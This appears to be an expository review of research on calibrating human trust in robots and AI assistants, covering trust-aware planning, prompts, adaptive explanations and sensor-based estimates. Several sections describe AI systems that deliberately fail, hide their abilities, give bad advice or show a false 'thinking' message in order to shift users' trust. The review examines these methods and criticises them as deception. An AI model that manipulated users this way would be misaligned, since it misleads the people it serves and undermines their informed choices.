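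Chen and colleagues plan the robot's actions using a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a method for choosing actions over time when part of the situation is hidden. To set one up, an engineer lists:

- the possible situations (here, which objects are still on the table and how much the person trusts the robot)
- the actions available, and how likely each is to lead to each new situation
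- what the robot can observe, and how likely each observation is
- the reward for each outcome

A computer then searches for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every set of probabilities the robot might hold. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with each step's reward counting 1% less than the one before. Trust itself earns no reward, but the robot may accept less reward now if an action reveals how much the person trusts it, or moves that trust to a level that will bring more reward later.

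### Building trust with a robot that always succeeded

Chen and colleagues compared their robot with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, 201 participants did the task with videos, and another 20 did it in person with a real arm. About half of them worked with each policy. The robot always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points.

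Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored higher than teams with the myopic robot, both online and in person. People intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. They intervened on the can 54% less often online and never in person. These are relative falls. With ten people in each in-person group, the 71% fall could mean that seven people intervened with the myopic robot and two with the trust-POMDP robot.

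These results don't show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot that always started with the bottles might have done just as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one. People may also step in less towards the end of a task for reasons other than trust, such as boredom.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, so the myopic robot gained a lot of trust when people let it take the glass at the start. Under their own model, a simpler explanation is that trust was already high by the end and had less room to rise. For the glass, trust should matter at the moment the robot reaches for it, and the myopic robot did so before it had earned any.

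*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to driving. In a simulator, 22 participants took one of two routes, and those on the route planned around trust generally gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards. But the planning assumed the car would handle every incident safely, so there was again no reason to lower trust.

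### When the robot will probably drop the glass

Chen and colleagues studied deliberate failure only in simulation. They kept their estimates of how people behave but gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try is then worth an average of −7.8 points (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. Under the computed policy, the robot reaches for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in before the robot has earned their trust.

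Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for picking up a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The new policy starts with the can to test the person's trust, because a bottle would reveal little about it and the robot is trying to protect the glass. If she takes the can herself, her trust is probably low already, so the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If she lets the robot take the can, her trust is probably high, so the robot fails with the bottles to lower it before reaching for the glass.

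By failing deliberately three times, the robot gives up at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. Each time the person takes the glass instead of letting the robot try, the team saves an average of 7.8 points. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, the failures are worthwhile if they raise the chance that she steps in by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage points, compared with picking up the bottles normally. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the robot gives up 3 points, so the failures must raise the chance by about 38 percentage points. With the values of γ and η used above, lowering trust from 6 to 5 raises the chance from 17% to 31%. This 14-point increase is enough when the reward per bottle is 0.3, but not when it is 1.

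Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that maximised trust instead of points. It starts with the glass too, partly because people are most likely to step in at the start, so they never see it fail. If they let it try, a failure then also loses less trust than a later one. But this robot's objective doesn't reward lowering the trust of someone who overestimates it, even when that trust will lead her to let it handle the glass.

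### How strong the simulated evidence is

Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the robot that maximised points averaged −1.36 and the robot that maximised trust averaged −1.65. With that many runs, even this small difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published test statistic implies that the difference was about 6% of the standard deviation between runs.

The difference also doesn't measure what deliberate failure adds. Measuring that would require comparing the robot with one that also maximised points but couldn't fail on purpose. The planning program presumably chose deliberate failure because it predicted a higher score, but the gain over starting with the glass could be tiny.

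Both scores are also poor. If the robot picked up the can and the bottles and the person took the glass, they would score 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. For the average to be as low as −1.36, the robot must still have tried to pick up the glass in at least 17% of runs, assuming it never dropped the can. The task required it to reach for every object in turn, and it could not leave the glass alone or ask the person to take it. Deliberate failure looks attractive partly because the robot had few other options.

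The simulation also depends on the model of how people behave. The version with trust fits participants' choices only slightly better than the one without it, with log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40 (higher is better). It has at least three more adjustable parameters, because it uses two for each object instead of one. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each, which would cancel nearly all of the 3.03-unit advantage. Trust may still affect when people step in, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

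### The aim and the method

The case for matching trust to ability requires much less than this, only that people who trust a machine less are more likely to take over, as Muir and Moray's operators were. If letting the robot try the glass is worth −7.8 points, then each percentage point added to the chance that the person steps in is worth about 0.08 points, whatever causes the increase.

Deliberate failure is an imprecise way to lower trust. This robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, so the person should trust it only with the bottles. Dropping the bottles on purpose makes her more cautious about the glasses, but it also misleads her about how well the robot handles bottles. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single level of trust for the whole robot is a limitation of their model.

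Three failures may not be enough to lower trust. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), trust fell among people whose robot made five or more errors. Among those who saw three or four errors, trust scores before and after the experiment largely overlapped. People may react differently to dropped bottles, but if their trust hardly changed, the robot would give up the points without any benefit.

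### Is deliberate failure deceptive?

A robot that drops a bottle on purpose misleads its user about what it can do. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them and so will take the dropped bottle for a real failure. The policy relies on this, because someone who suspected a trick would have no reason to think the robot less capable.

One defence of the staged failure is that the robot is working towards the same score as the person, who ends up with a more accurate view of its chances with the glass. Chen and colleagues also point out that their arm can't speak. But it could still signal in other ways, and a good outcome doesn't mean that the person agreed to the method. An owner could agree in advance to occasional staged failures, as office workers agree to fire drills, but might then dismiss real failures as staged.

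Researchers who stage robot errors work under safeguards that a household robot would lack. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), researchers had a care robot leave shaving cream on people's legs, or reach too far and press on them, without warning participants that the errors would be intentional. But a university board had approved the study, the experimenters could stop the robot, and they told participants the truth at the end.

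The robot's goals may also differ from its user's. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a robot that can carry two plates but brings only one, so that the person will think it can't carry more and will fetch the other herself. This saves the robot effort but makes more work for her.

They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing deliberate failure with people. Ten participants balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the participants would take over. The participants did more of the work in those trials, but the pendulum spent less time upright. They were also less inclined to agree that the robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60), although it was. They felt they understood the robot's goal about equally well in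 both kinds of trial, so many of them were probably misled without realising it.

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where patients need to do more of the work themselves. The pendulum task is a poor test of the wine glass case, though, because the robot could balance the pendulum and the team did worse when the robot held back.

### Could trust stay too low?

The table-clearing simulation ends once the table is clear, so it leaves out any later harm from low trust. Suppose the deliberate failures raise by 30 percentage points the chance that the person takes the glass. The team then saves an expected 0.3 × 7.8 = 2.34 points and gives up 0.9, for a net gain of 1.44. If she still distrusts the robot the next day and clears three bottles and a can by herself, the team misses out on 2.9 points, about twice what it gained.

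The robot might regain her trust by picking up bottles, which people tend to let it try, but only if she lets it work. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how trust changes when people work with a robot that delivers medicine. When people with low trust controlled the robot by hand, their trust stayed low with an estimated probability of 1. An estimate of exactly 1 may reflect limited data.

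Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, warn that people's trust will collapse when they find out that a robot has deceived them. They simulated a card game in which a robot advises a human partner. When the robot learned only to maximise the team's performance, it gave bad advice to partners who distrusted it, because it expected them to do the opposite. The simulated partner's trust changes only when she acts and sees whether the advice was right, so she can't discover the deception. The fear of a collapse is reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test it.

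*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) found similar behaviour in a simulated robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before entering a site. The robot manipulated trust only when it was programmed to assume that people who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it recommended. When it was programmed to assume that they would ignore it and use their own judgement, it gave honest advice. The wrong assumption lowered the team's score. Among people who began with low trust and ignored advice they distrusted, the manipulative robot's team averaged −809 points, compared with −711 for the honest robot's team.

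Lowering trust is harder to defend here than in the wine glass case, because the robot could have given good advice. Guo and colleagues corrected the behaviour by adding a reward for gaining trust. The added reward did little harm when people trusted the robot at the start. But when people began with low trust and actually did the opposite of what the robot advised, it lowered the team's average from −768 to −833. Seeking trust can therefore reduce performance even when the robot deserves to be trusted.

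A small experiment suggests how discovering that a robot had failed on purpose might affect a real person's trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a guessing game with a robot that at one point became mean or played against them. Among the 14 people they analysed, moral trust fell sharply, while trust in the robot's performance showed no significant change. Trust rose again after the robot apologised and behaved well. If people reacted to staged failures in the same way, a user who found out might decide that the robot was dishonest but capable, and go back to letting it take the glass. With only 14 people, though, the study could easily have missed a fall in performance trust.

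### Robots that signal their limits or ask for help

Later experiments with people tested alternatives to failing on purpose. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, let their robot choose actions that show what it can't do, and gave it extra reward when the person's beliefs about its abilities were accurate. They note that a robot can do this without really failing. Theirs hovered over a packet of sweets too small for it to pick up.

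Participants collected items on a shopping list with the robot over five rounds. Lee and colleagues analysed data from 24 of the 28 people they recruited. Teams with this robot scored higher in the last three rounds than teams with an ordinary one, and participants trusted it more at the end. The ordinary robot kept no model of anyone's abilities, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hovering. It does suggest that a robot can reveal its limits without losing trust overall.

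A robot can also ask the person to take over. *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a POMDP with two levels of trust for a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. A successful attempt earns 3 points, a failure loses 4, an interruption by the person earns nothing and a request for help earns 1. If the person never interrupts, an attempt with success probability p earns 3p − 4(1 − p) points on average. This is less than the 1 point for asking when p is below 5/7, or about 0.71, so the robot should then ask for help.

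Trust affects this decision because people with low trust tend to interrupt more. At p = 0.8, an attempt is worth 1.6 points if the person always lets the robot finish, so the robot should go ahead. If she interrupts half the time, the attempt is worth 0.8, and asking is better. In a second experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues found that a policy that took trust into account outperformed the best policy that ignored it. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) reports a similar result when people had a second task to do simultaneously: for most participants, a policy based on trust did better than one that always attempted the job.

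Mangalindan and colleagues also estimate that a robot can raise people's trust in it by asking for help with difficult objects. A table-clearing robot that could ask for help might therefore get the person to take the wine glass without lowering her trust.

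## Ways to raise or lower trust to the right level

To correct a user's trust, a robot needs at least a rough estimate of whether she trusts it too much or too little, though it can ask for help with a wine glass without knowing anything about her. Researchers have built systems that make this estimate while people use them, and have tested corrections ranging from an on-screen warning to a forced pause.

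### The control loop

A system of this kind repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much the person trusts the system.
2. Estimate how reliable the system is on the task at hand.
3. Subtract the reliability from the trust.
4. If the gap is large, do something to close it.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that runs this loop while people use it for hiring, financial or legal work. The chatbot estimates the person's trust (H) and its own trustworthiness (M), each on a scale from 0 to 1. If H − M is above a threshold, it counts as overtrust, and if H − M is below minus the threshold, it counts as undertrust. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the chatbot would react sooner where the risks were higher.

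After each answer, people accept or reject it and fill in four short ratings, such as how reliable the answer seemed. The chatbot uses both the decision and the ratings to update H, with about 85% of the weight on the decision.

To update M, a researcher watches the session and labels events as good or bad signs. The software then assigns shares of belief to "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and sets M to the trustworthy share plus half the undecided share. At the start, the trustworthy share was 0.85 and the undecided share was 0.15, so M was 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925.

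Fifteen people used the chatbot, for 144 steps in total. Without telling them, the researcher sometimes put faults into the answers or had the chatbot correct or explain them. One participant with no legal background, working on a legal task, produced these figures:

| Step | What happened | H | M | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answers yet | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
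| 3 | The researcher added a fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Undertrust |
| 4 | The participant reported more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Overtrust |
| 5 | The researcher added another fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Overtrust |
| 6 | The participant reacted to the fault | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Overtrust |
| 8 | The chatbot corrected its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |
| 9 | The participant noticed an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Undertrust |
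| 10 | The chatbot had explained its answer | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Calibrated |

The gap at step 5 is large partly because of timing. The software lowered M before the participant had seen the faulty answer, but could lower H only after the participant had rated it. A loop that reacted immediately would have warned the participant about misplaced trust before they had a chance to correct it.

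### When an estimate is wrong

The starting value of M came from the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. That score is weak evidence of how well the model handles a particular employment dispute. The participants' starting values of H ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the chatbot classed all fifteen as undertrusting before they had seen any answers.

In that state, the screen showed a message that the system generally performs well and that "you can rely on it to improve efficiency". If the chatbot was right about 60% of the time on the legal task, the participant in the table, who started at 0.658, would have trusted it slightly too much, and the message would have encouraged more trust.

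Mistakes in H can be just as harmful. Someone who accepts an answer because she already agreed with it or is short of time will seem to trust the chatbot more than she does. If the chatbot then warns her, she may start rejecting good advice.

The two errors combine as follows:

measured gap = real gap + error in H − error in M

Suppose a person's trust is perfectly calibrated, so the real gap is zero, and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measured gap will still be outside the legal threshold of 0.06 about two-thirds of the time. In the study, the gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps (72%), and nobody can tell how many of those gaps were real. A threshold of about 0.15 would have reduced the share to half of the steps.

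The thresholds also failed to make the chatbot react most often where the risks were highest. The gap exceeded the threshold on 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial ones, because the gaps on legal tasks happened to be smaller. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the type of task and recording the basis for each estimate, so that the system can identify which of the two estimates is wrong.

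Even an accurate feedback loop for adjusting trust may intervene when it doesn't need to. A large gap between trust and reliability does harm only when the two are on opposite sides of the break-even point, the reliability at which using the automation is no better or worse than working without it. It would be better to intervene only in those cases.

The loop also needs an action that narrows the gap between H and M. The chatbot's standard warning for overtrust, which asked people to check the output carefully, left H unchanged on 21 of the 26 steps where it appeared alone. Explanations tended to raise trust, and narrowed the gap on only one of four overtrusting steps. Corrections narrowed it on six of six, but largely because the researcher scored each correction as a good sign and so raised M. Even so, a system can close an overtrust gap by doing the job better, without lowering anyone's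 trust.

### Showing how confident the system is

The simplest correction is to show people how reliable the system is at each moment and let them adjust their trust. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in good conditions and 50% in bad ones, and the two are equally common. A person working alone is right 75% of the time in both. If she knows only the system's average of 70%, she should do everything herself. If she also knows its current reliability, she can use it in good conditions and work alone in bad ones, which makes her right 82.5% of the time.

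McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) tested whether pilots use an automated aid better when they can see its current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator with an aid that advised on icing. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight. The pilots who saw the changing figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

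By contrast, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that showing an automated aid's confidence did not change how accurately people used it, how long they took or how much they trusted it. It suggests that such displays may matter more when people have a second task and little time to check the advice. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots also had to fly the aircraft, so the two results may be compatible.

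People also have to notice the display and work out what it means for their next decision. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out that watching it constantly adds to their workload. Some researchers have therefore switched to prompts that appear only when they seem necessary.

### Prompts when behaviour suggests a mistake

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people inspect roads for potholes using a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The researchers had told participants that people inspecting by hand were right 75% of the time on average.

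The software judged trust by people's choices, without asking them about it. It counted a choice as overtrusting if the person used the drone when inspecting by hand would have been more reliable. With equal stakes, the drone is worth using only if its reliability exceeds the person's own success rate, so this rule tests whether trust is above that rate while reliability is below it. A prompt appeared when someone made an overtrusting choice after making at least one in the previous two checkpoints.

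Participants saw or heard one of four prompts, or none. All participants had an on-screen indicator of the drone's current reliability. The analysis covers the 116 people who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
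| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed what they did, even though they could hear the storm and see the indicator drop. The written message changed their behaviour by far the most. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked because it referred to the choice itself, while the other prompts only signalled that something was wrong.

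The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but they were about as large as we would expect from the changes in behaviour. People who inspected by hand in bad weather were right 86% of the time. Someone who inspected by hand at 63% of checkpoints should be right 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 73% of the time, and someone who did so at 22% should be right 58% of the time. The groups scored 72% and 60%. The study was probably too small to detect a real improvement.

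The message's effect on people's trust is less clear. They may have concluded that the drone was unreliable, or just followed the screen's suggestion. The rule could also count impatience as trust, because time was limited and the researchers expected manual inspection to take about 15 seconds, compared with 10 for the drone. In a further experiment with 70 people, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada found that a simple prompt also helped people who were using the drone too little.

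*Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) points out that a rule based on past mistakes cannot prevent the first ones. Such a rule also ignores what the person has seen, such as which tasks the machine failed at. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) tries to solve both problems with a model that learns from the history of the collaboration to predict whether the person is about to rely on the machine.

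Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather in their experiment, so they knew when people would do better than the drone. Few real systems would have this advantage. A system that can't detect the conditions in which it performs badly will not show the prompt when people need it.

### Asking for help

The grocery-shelf robot described earlier adjusts its behaviour to the person's trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) first used data from 33 people to estimate how they behaved. When obstacles blocked the robot's path to an object, people with high trust let it try 94% of the time, compared with 43% for people with low trust.

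The robot succeeded at 75% of these difficult jobs. Under the scoring described earlier, and allowing for interruptions, an attempt was worth about 1.18 points when trust was high and 0.54 when it was low, while asking for help was worth 1 point. The best policy was therefore to ask for help on difficult jobs unless the probability that trust was high was above about 0.73, and never to ask on easy ones.

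Eighteen new participants each worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 points with the robot that asked and 69 with the one that didn't. On a trust questionnaire, participants averaged 44.0 beforehand, 50.7 after working with the robot that asked and 44.9 after working with the other.

Most of the robot's advantage could have come simply from asking for help, so the comparison doesn't show that it needed to track anyone's trust. A robot that asked for help on every difficult job would have earned 1 point each time, only slightly less than the 1.18 points that an attempt was worth under high trust.

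There is also little evidence that asking raised trust directly. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that a request on a difficult job turned low trust into high trust 13% of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The higher questionnaire scores may instead reflect the failures the robot avoided by asking.

### Explanations matched to the level of trust

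In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) varied what an assistant told people according to how much they trusted it. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then found out who had been right and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Each version of the experiment had 30 members of the public or 20 doctors.

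The researchers looked at problems where doctors had at first disagreed with the assistant. When the doctors' trust was high, they switched to the assistant's wrong answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected the assistant's correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

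| What the assistant added | When | Effect on the error it targeted | Effect on correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in favour | Trust of 4 or lower | 13–31% less rejection of correct advice | 10–19% more |
| Reasons against | Trust above 8 | 10–23% less acceptance of wrong advice | 8–20% more |

The ranges cover the different tasks and assistants, and apply only when trust was low or high enough to trigger the change. Srinivasan and Thomason also found that the benefits added up when they used the two changes together.

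Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. Always giving reasons in favour of the assistant's answer made the doctors' decisions less accurate than giving no explanations. Always giving reasons against it also backfired in one version, where the assistant overstated its confidence and participants trusted it highly. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see explanations with every answer see too many misleading ones, or stop reading them carefully.

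Some of the benefit may come from having time to think, because participants who saw reasons in favour had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In another experiment, people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice whenever their trust was above 8. The wait reduced their mistakes about when to follow the advice, even though they received no new information.

The method uses only half of the control loop, because it responds to trust without estimating reliability. At a trust rating of 9, the method presents reasons against the answer even if the assistant is nearly always right. That was reasonable here because the assistants were right 64% or 71% of the time, but it would be a poor rule for a much more accurate assistant.

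The assistant also relied on people reporting how much they trusted it after every problem, which few would do in ordinary use. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the assistant, they could not reliably identify when it was low or high. Other researchers hope to estimate trust from sensor data instead.

### Telling people about limitations

Many products describe their limitations once, before people start using them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 418 people in the UK and an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Everyone received a basic introduction. Four of the five groups also saw two example predictions. The system was confident about both, unsure about both, or confident about only one. One group that saw the mixed examples also learned that rotating, blurring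 or brightening the same photograph could greatly change the system's prediction.

Participants rated their trust in each of 15 predictions. People who had learned about this weakness gave different ratings from those who had seen no examples, but the difference was inconsistent across the ways of scoring calibration. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's existing tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unsure made no detectable difference.

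Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But the sets differed in accuracy, which was part of the calibration score. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people whose set was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate would be 20 points off, even if nobody had noticed how accurate their set was. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

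Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which isn't surprising because the researchers didn't tell them which predictions were right. Describing a limitation might work better when it applies, such as when someone uploads a blurred photograph, but this study didn't test that.

### How an assistant's wording affects trust

People also trust a language model because of its style, whether or not its answer is correct. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, 477 people each asked what they thought was a new AI assistant one health question and got a wrong answer, such as the claim that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026), writing for Sundar's university in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

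Liao and Sundar also tested whether people would trust the assistant less if they could check its answer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence. Some of them had to click it, and the rest could choose whether to. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, which nearly half of those with a choice did.

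People who chose to click the button may already have been more suspicious, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of checking. A good verification tool should lower people's trust in wrong answers and help them keep their trust in correct ones, but every answer in the experiment was wrong, so it could test only the first.

Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. A language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, which is one reason to be careful about using explanations to raise trust.

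Stated confidence is more useful if it matches how often the assistant is right. One of Srinivasan and Thomason's assistants reported its confidence accurately, while another overstated it. Low trust was most common with the overconfident assistant, but that assistant was also less accurate, so its overconfidence may not have been the cause. Participants learned the right answer every time, but people often don't in ordinary use, so an overconfident assistant may keep their trust for much longer.

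Hedges such as "it may be that" help people decide when to trust an assistant only if it hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and hedges on 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. Only 8 of the 18 hedged answers (44%) are right, compared with 72 of the other 82 (88%). Someone who needs an answer to be at least 70% likely to be right before accepting it should check the hedged answers and accept the rest. If the assistant hedged on half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, hedged and unhedged answers would both be right 80% of the time, and the hedges would not help that person decide which answers to check.

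### Warnings that also discourage good reliance

A warning that appears with every answer, like constant hedging, doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and the warning lowers people's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, people will accept 4 fewer wrong ones and 16 fewer right ones.

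Suppose a rejected answer is worth nothing. A warning that reduces acceptance equally for right and wrong answers then helps only if the system's reliability is below break-even, the level at which accepting every answer does as much good as harm. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, this means that a wrong answer must do more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, in which case people shouldn't have been relying on the assistant in the first place. If the system is above break-even, a useful warning has to reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

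Okamura and Yamada's prompts came close to this because they appeared only in the storm, when using the drone was usually a mistake. If the same prompts had appeared in good weather, they would have pushed people to stop using a drone that was right 90% of the time and do the work themselves, which they got right about 80% of the time.

Srinivasan and Thomason checked for this side effect by adding the rate at which people accepted wrong advice to the rate at which they rejected correct advice. They found that their adaptive explanations lowered the total. The sum gives both errors equal weight, but rejecting a correct diagnosis and accepting a wrong one may not be equally serious for a patient.

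### Repairing trust after an error

After an error, people may trust a system less than it deserves. The usual remedies are to explain what went wrong or to correct it. Ding and colleagues found that participants' estimated trust rose after five of the nine corrections in their study and fell after three. They suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw the person hadn't noticed.

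Some later successes may help restore trust after a failure, but probably not all. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that low trust became high 64% of the time when the robot succeeded at a difficult job, but never when it succeeded at an easy one. Both figures are uncertain because participants seldom had low trust. If the difference is real, a robot that switches to easy jobs after a failure may be slow to regain its user's trust.

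*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI system gains trust by correcting someone else. The 157 participants asked an adviser to plan their university courses. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and in some of those an AI system helped to catch the mistake. Everyone ended up with a correct timetable. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they didn't trust the AI more for correcting it. Participants dealt with the adviser and not the AI, so the result may not apply when the AI gives the advice.

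Trust should be repaired only if the error has lowered it too far. If a driver thought her car could handle roadworks and then sees it fail there, her trust may have fallen by the right amount. An apology that restored it would leave her in as much danger as before. If the manufacturer fixes the fault, her trust should rise again, and telling her what has changed gives her a reason to trust the car more. In Jelínek and Fischer's guessing game, trust recovered after the robot apologised and also behaved well, so it isn't clear how much the apology contributed.

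### Manipulation and commercial interest

A system that estimates a person's trust and changes it could easily manipulate them. One of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments shows how small the step from adjusting trust to manipulation can be. When people's trust was low, the screen displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer appeared. The assistant was doing no extra reasoning. The researchers wanted to see whether people would value its advice more if they thought it was reasoning for longer. The message didn't improve people's decisions, but if it had, a company would have had a reason to use it.

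An assistant arguably can't avoid influencing trust. It has to use some tone of voice and give some amount of detail, and Liao and Sundar's results suggest that these choices affect what people believe. This gives designers a reason to pay attention to trust, but it doesn't justify a false message.

A more useful test is whether the method would still work if the user knew what the system was doing and why. A forced pause would probably pass, since people would still have time to think. So would an accurate confidence figure or a button that checks the evidence. The thinking message does not pass, because it could raise trust only in people who believed it. Neither does a deliberate failure that the user takes for a real one.

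Adaptive explanations are harder to judge. Every reason the assistant gives may be true, but it gives users who doubt it reasons for its advice and users who trust it reasons against. A user who discovered this might feel that the assistant was managing her. The designers could reduce the problem by telling users about the policy and letting them ask for both sides at any time. Whether the explanations would still work as well is an open question.

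Commercial interest makes manipulation more likely. A company that charges for each use gains when people trust its product more, even if they already trust it too much, so it has a good reason to correct undertrust and a weaker one to correct overtrust. Researchers haven't offset this imbalance. Ding and colleagues observe that work on correcting trust has concentrated on disuse, and that people outside the field have developed most of the ways to reduce reliance.

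When people trust a product too much, a visible failure can drive customers away or lead to a lawsuit, but the company has little reason to act on errors that customers never notice, such as a slightly wrong answer about health. Outside evaluators could check whether a company's adjustments reduce both excessive and insufficient trust by measuring how often users accept wrong answers and reject right ones with the adjustments on and off. A company whose adjustments reduced only the rejection of right answers would then have to explain why.

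The right level of trust is partly a factual question. If a program files 90% of an office worker's invoices correctly, she should expect it to be right 90% of the time. Whether she should use it also depends on how much a mistake would harm her. A colleague with more to lose might agree with her about the program's reliability and still reasonably refuse to use it. This is an argument for systems that report how reliable they are and let users decide whether to rely on them.

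The factual part still involves choices, because a designer has to decide which past cases resemble the present one and what counts as a success. The designers of Ding and colleagues' chatbot used a general test as the standard, so the chatbot told people they could rely on it. For advice like that in Benk and Sokol's example of the hiker in the storm, people may not even agree on which question the system should have answered. A system that adjusts trust in such cases would promote its designers' view of good advice, so users should be able to see the standard it uses and switch the adjustments off.

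## Heart rate and skin conductance as signs of trust

A system could try to estimate people's trust continuously from sensors on the body, without interrupting them to ask for ratings. A chest strap or wristband records the heartbeat, and a pair of electrodes on the skin records sweating. Both change under stress, so researchers have tried to use them to tell when a person is uneasy about a machine.

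### What the sensors record

The autonomic nervous system controls things people don't consciously manage, such as heartbeat and sweating. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action ("fight or flight") and speeds the heart up, while its parasympathetic branch supports rest and digestion and slows the heart down. With no signals from either, an adult's heart would beat roughly 100 times a minute, and at rest the parasympathetic branch keeps it well below that. A driver's heart rate can therefore rise because the sympathetic branch has become more active or because the parasympathetic branch has become less active, and researchers can't tell which from the rate alone.

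Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. Parasympathetic signals can change the timing of the next beat, while sympathetic signals take several seconds to act. In a relaxed person, parasympathetic signals constantly adjust the heart rate, letting it rise slightly on each breath in and lowering it on each breath out. Under stress, this influence weakens and the beats become more evenly spaced, so low variability is usually a sign of stress.

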